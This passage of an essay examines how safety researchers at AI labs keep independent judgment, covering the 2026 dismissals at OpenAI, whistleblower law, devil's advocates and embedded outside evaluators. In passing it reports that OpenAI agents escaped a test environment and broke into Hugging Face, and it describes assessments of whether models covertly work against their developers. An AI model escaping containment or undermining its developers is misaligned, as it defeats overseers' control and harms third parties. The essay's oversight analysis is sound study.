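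He added that executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press but "express fear privately" (quoted in Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*). Evan Hubinger, a veteran on the Alignment Stress-Testing team, spoke openly. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A recruit on Hubinger's team would have a veteran critic to learn from, as Tomas did with Moira.

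Robinson's case is harder to interpret. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 launches before writing an essay for *The Atlantic* that called the company's culture broken. Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds* reports that he objected to its "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

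Joshua Achiam, who overlapped with him at OpenAI, said Robinson had not arrived with pre-formed opinions about existential risk. Selection therefore doesn't explain his criticism well. He may have absorbed the company's optimism for three years and then rejected it, which would mean the dampening was temporary. Or he may have judged the optimism reasonable for earlier models and unreasonable for recent ones, which he considered far more dangerous than models from six months earlier. His essay fits both accounts, and only a record of his opinions in 2023 and 2024 could distinguish them.

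### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). All three had been publicly critical while employed there. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

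In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that investigated the break-in. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had done it, without giving details or putting anything in writing. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing drafts and kept his managers informed. Wang says she still had access to an executive's email after asking the company to remove that access, opened one sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes.

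OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and promised to remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* includes the full statement.

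According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Security staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason they lost their jobs. The three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters.

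OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. The company may have been responding to a real breach, enforcing its rules more strictly against people who had become a nuisance, or both.

The effect on other staff does not depend on the answer. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside organizations or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand, and he has an interest in saying it, but one would expect such fear after three sudden dismissals with no published explanation. The dismissals also removed three of OpenAI's best-known internal critics in one day, so a survey of the remaining safety staff would find them more agreeable than before, even if nobody had changed their mind.

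### Observations that would separate the explanations

The 2026 cases show that dissent survives at frontier labs, including among people who have spent years close to model building. We can't tell from them how much dissent has disappeared, because nobody can count the people who had doubts and lost them. Four explanations for silence remain possible, and their predictions differ.

| Observation | Dampening by the team | Persuasion by evidence | Selection | Fear of reprisal |
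|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private opinions, before joining and a year later | Move towards those of teammates | Move with the evidence, in either direction | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Recruits with the same information on different teams | Grow apart | Grow alike | Differ from the first day | Differ in what they say aloud |
| Anonymous answers compared with signed ones | Similar | Similar | Similar | Anonymous ones more critical |
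| Opinions after leaving | Drift back slowly | Change only with new facts | Stay the same | More critical in public at once |

The most useful test of embedding would be to compare teams within a lab that assigned recruits to them at random, or at least without regard to their opinions. The July 2026 merger of OpenAI's safety and research teams is hard to use as a natural experiment because the break-in at Hugging Face happened the same month and could also have changed people's opinions.

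Fear is difficult to measure by asking people directly, because frightened people may not trust a promise of anonymity. Survey researchers can use a list experiment instead. Half the staff see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "The lab should not train its next model." If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 30 per cent of staff agree with the added statement, and the survey does not reveal which individuals do. If only 10 per cent agree when they have to give their names, about 20 per cent are hiding their opinion. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the 30 per cent estimate could be off by about 12 points either way, so a lab would have to survey far more people than its safety staff.

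Timing could also help distinguish dampening by onboarding from fear caused by the dismissals. Dampening should build up over a newcomer's first year and vary by team, while fear should appear within days of 1 October 2026, both in people who joined last month and in those who joined in 2022. If OpenAI logs the safety concerns that staff raise, it could count them by month and length of service. A fall only among staff who work with outside evaluators would suggest that they took the dismissals as a warning about outside contact and that other staff still felt free to object.

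## Arrangements meant to protect independent judgment

Safety researchers may keep quiet about their doubts because they fear dismissal, and a good mentor does little to change that. They may also stop having doubts, in which case freedom to speak does not help. Anyone choosing an arrangement to protect their judgment has to decide which of these problems to solve. Almost nobody has tested such arrangements at an AI lab, so most of the evidence concerns auditors, bank examiners and laboratory groups.

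### Mentors, managers and rotation

Suppose Sam, whom Petra taught to blame badly worded questions, also talks once a month to Ruth, who tests models for a government institute. These talks weaken the serial transmission of Petra's habits, because Sam hears a second interpretation of the same kind of event. In Solomon Asch's line-matching experiments, participants gave in to the majority only a quarter as often when one other person in the room answered correctly as when they faced the majority alone.

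Ruth can give Sam only limited help because his results are confidential. He can ask her how often bad wording explains alarming answers at her institute, but he can't show her the answer that worries him. A mentor in another department of the lab could look at it, but would probably share the lab's reasons for building the model.

Outside ties may help even when nobody discusses a particular case. Michael Bamber and Venkataraman Iyer (2007) surveyed practising auditors and found that those who identified strongly with a client were more willing to accept its preferred accounting, while those who identified strongly with their profession were less willing. This is a correlation, so it may be that independent-minded people simply feel closer to their profession.

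A separate reporting line removes a manager's power to reward agreement. The cases of NASA's safety office and the embedded reporters in Iraq suggest that the line may also need separate funding, and that it may do more to protect people's freedom to speak than to keep their judgment independent.

Rotation interrupts the friendships and exchanged favours that build up when the same people work together for years. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), Klaus Abbink had one player offer bribes to another, who could take the money and make a decision that harmed everyone else. When players changed partners every round instead of keeping the same one, bribes fell by almost half and harmful decisions due to bribery fell by two thirds. A milder version can occur at a lab without anyone being corrupt, as when a tester lets a weak result pass because an engineer helped her last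 month.

Rotation reduces competence. If a tester needs 18 months to master a post and moves every 24, she is fully competent for only a quarter of her time. Moving between teams also exposes her to several views of how to test a model, but she probably hears the same justification for training it on each one.

### Red lines written down in advance

A red line here is a condition under which a researcher has decided to object or resign. Writing it down before joining guards against gradual change like that of Schein's graduate, who hardly noticed his standards shifting over five years.

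Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) found a similar effect over a span of seconds when they repeated Asch's task but had some participants write down their answer before hearing anyone else's. Those participants followed the group much less often, even when they expected to throw the paper away unseen. Writing on a pad that they wiped after each answer reduced conformity less.

A written line can preserve a mistake as easily as a sound judgment, which is also the weakness of slow learning in March's model. A vague line such as "I will leave if the lab becomes reckless" gives Moira little protection, because her idea of recklessness may change along with her colleagues'. A more specific one, such as "I will object if the lab trains a larger model before tests can predict how the current one behaves in use", is harder to reinterpret. She could add what evidence would change her mind, and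 ask a friend outside the lab to read the statement back to her each year. No published study shows whether safety researchers who do this behave differently.

### Speaking and publishing

The right to publish lets researchers keep an outside audience, which Hanna, the professor, would lose if her lab kept every result confidential. The right to criticize a former employer helps future newcomers, who would otherwise hear mainly from people who stayed.

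OpenAI restricted the second right until 2024. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company and to keep that promise secret. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and said the shares at stake were about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within a week, the company told former staff it would not enforce the terms and said it was removing them from its standard paperwork.

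Two months later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that his company had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. He said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public or disclosing that the clause existed.

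These promises leave confidentiality rules in place. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it gave its information rules, not criticism, as the reason. Ordinary review before publication can also wear people down. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company but had become too much for him. As in his case, restrictions on publishing can push out the people who most want an outside audience, which leaves the remaining staff more alike.

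### Reporting channels and the law

Anonymous channels and whistleblower laws reduce the fear of reprisal, but they only help people who already think something is wrong. They don't stop a newcomer from absorbing a team's outlook, which can keep the newcomer from seeing a problem to report.

OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for staff in March 2024, two months before the dispute over its exit terms. A company can therefore have a hotline while its paperwork discourages criticism. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied internal reporting systems at American companies and found that those whose staff reported more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements, though this may be because better-run companies receive more reports. On a team of six, the details of an anonymous complaint may identify its author. Newcomers also learn nothing from reports they never see. Tomas learned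 from Moira's letters partly because she signed them.

The main American law written for these employees is California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from punishing certain staff for telling the authorities, or someone at the company with the power to investigate, about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

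This protects only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not have been covered. Moira is covered, but a letter arguing that the next model is unwise may not describe a specific danger. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but a lab can pursue a strategy that alarms its staff without breaching the act. None of these rules gives staff a general right to criticize lawful plans in public.

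Evidence from other industries suggests that legal protection alone may not be enough. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 per cent said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where the law often lets them claim a share of the money recovered, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The California act lets successful plaintiffs recover their legal fees but offers no reward for reporting.

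### Appointed and sincere dissenters

A lab could also try to guarantee disagreement by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority regardless of his or her own beliefs.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared sincere dissent with dissent from an assigned devil's advocate. In some groups, one member argued for a minority position that the others took to be sincere. In the rest, the member argued for it as a devil's advocate, and the experimenters varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three versions of the role. In a companion experiment the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that, after the discussion, people who had heard a devil's advocate tended to come up with further arguments for the view they already held.

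Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) found a similar result with 201 employees and managers. They put the participants into groups of three to decide on a business problem, then let them request further reading. Groups that agreed from the start mostly asked for articles supporting their choice. Appointing a devil's advocate reduced this bias less than including a member who really preferred another option.

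The experiments were short discussions among people who would not have to work together afterwards. An appointed critic at a lab might have a year and a budget, and could demonstrate a fault instead of just arguing that one exists. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team has such a task, and its leader, Evan Hubinger, also says publicly that he is worried. The experiments suggest that hiring people who hold the critical view matters more than giving someone the title of critic, and that a manager who asks a contented employee to "play the critic" in a release meeting may leave everyone more confident in the original plan.

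### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The lab cannot promote or dismiss these evaluators, so their judgments don't affect their careers in the way an employee's can. They also give staff someone other than a colleague to talk to.

Anthropic has partly carried out its pledge. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which it published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six members have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions,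 which METR may question publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom, and SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, still needs approval to publish.

Two METR reviews published on 5 November came from a separate, earlier arrangement, but they show how much redaction can matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were allowed to say that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative, and they did. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish accepted that this made their work harder to check, but argued that the details would help others go faster.

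METR's evaluators still disagreed with Anthropic on some points after spending about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also thought the company's public report understated how fast its work was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

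### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Two of the tasks involve reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
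| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second, broader assessment depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, unpaid; nothing published about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training, including reinforcement learning | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

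OpenAI also controls much of what the assessors hear. It chooses which staff Apollo may interview, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Under terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo may publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

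Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's and that OpenAI must approve the nonprofit's staff. But Transluce will give an unredacted report to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee and may take complaints there directly. Since that committee can delay a release, this route could matter more than the public report.

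Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that the assessments are very narrow in scope. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back. thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not already on the list.

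By December one assessor was also complaining. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, saying that OpenAI had treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but the complaint is consistent with the objections others raised in November.

### Can assessors go native?

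Assessors differ from new employees in ways that should protect their independent judgment. They arrive as a team, know roughly when they will leave, and have another employer who judges their work. Like auditors, they can have a custodial orientation toward their own role and still be severe critics.

Experience with bank examiners is less reassuring. American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and avoided confrontation. One person told him of seeing examiners adopt the bank's outlook within three weeks of arriving.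 This is only one person's recollection, but even Transluce's stay is twice that long.

Boero also reports that Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR's team like colleagues, while the team does not share what it learns with the rest of METR. The friendliness should help the evaluators find things out, but Jones linked this kind of support with accepting a role as given. The barrier also leaves the evaluators without an outside colleague like the one Sam has in Ruth.

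The number of evaluators matters for the same reason. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people with an employee's access also face as many documents as an employee does. They will probably have to ask insiders which documents matter. Assessors who can talk only to approved staff depend on insiders even more, as Nadia did when she asked Petra all her questions. Open access would let them compare accounts, as Omar did. Narrow access may limit friendships, but it lets the company choose who explains events.

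The prospect of further work also creates pressure. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027, which gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. METR takes no payment from the labs, though KSL notes that the labs give it free use of their models.

METR's disagreement with Anthropic and Apollo's complaint are evidence against rapid capture, but neither shows whether the assessors' views had shifted. Evaluators could record their estimates of a lab's risks when they arrive and when they leave. Replacements with the same clearance could then judge the same documents without having met the staff. If the replacements were consistently more worried than the departing evaluators, the lab had probably influenced those evaluators, unless they had learned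 something that the documents leave out.

### Evidence and costs

| Arrangement | Mechanism it interrupts | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor outside the team | Learning one veteran's view | Asch's ally effect; no test at a lab | Confidentiality limits what they can discuss |
| Separate reporting line | Rewards for agreeing with the team | Let NASA officials object; embedded reporters still softened | Slower influence on the team's decisions |
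| Rotation | Friendships and exchanged favours | Smaller bribes in a laboratory game | Lost expertise |
| Written red lines | Unnoticed drift | Less conformity in a laboratory task | May preserve mistakes |
| Right to speak and publish | Loss of outside readers and of leavers' accounts | Cases only, such as OpenAI's exit terms | Leaks and help to competitors |
| Anonymous channel | Fear of reprisal | Fewer later lawsuits where staff report more; correlation only | Hard to investigate; colleagues don't hear the concern |
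| Whistleblower law | Fear of reprisal | Named whistleblowers often suffer; financial rewards seem to help | Litigation; little cover for disputes about strategy |
| Appointed devil's advocate | Lack of opposing arguments | Weaker than sincere dissent in experiments | May strengthen the original view |
| Hiring sincere critics | Selection of like-minded staff | More and better solutions in experiments | Conflict; critics may soften or leave |
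| Embedded assessors | Dependence on the lab for a career | METR disagreed publicly after 11 weeks | Redactions; possible capture; risk to trade secrets |
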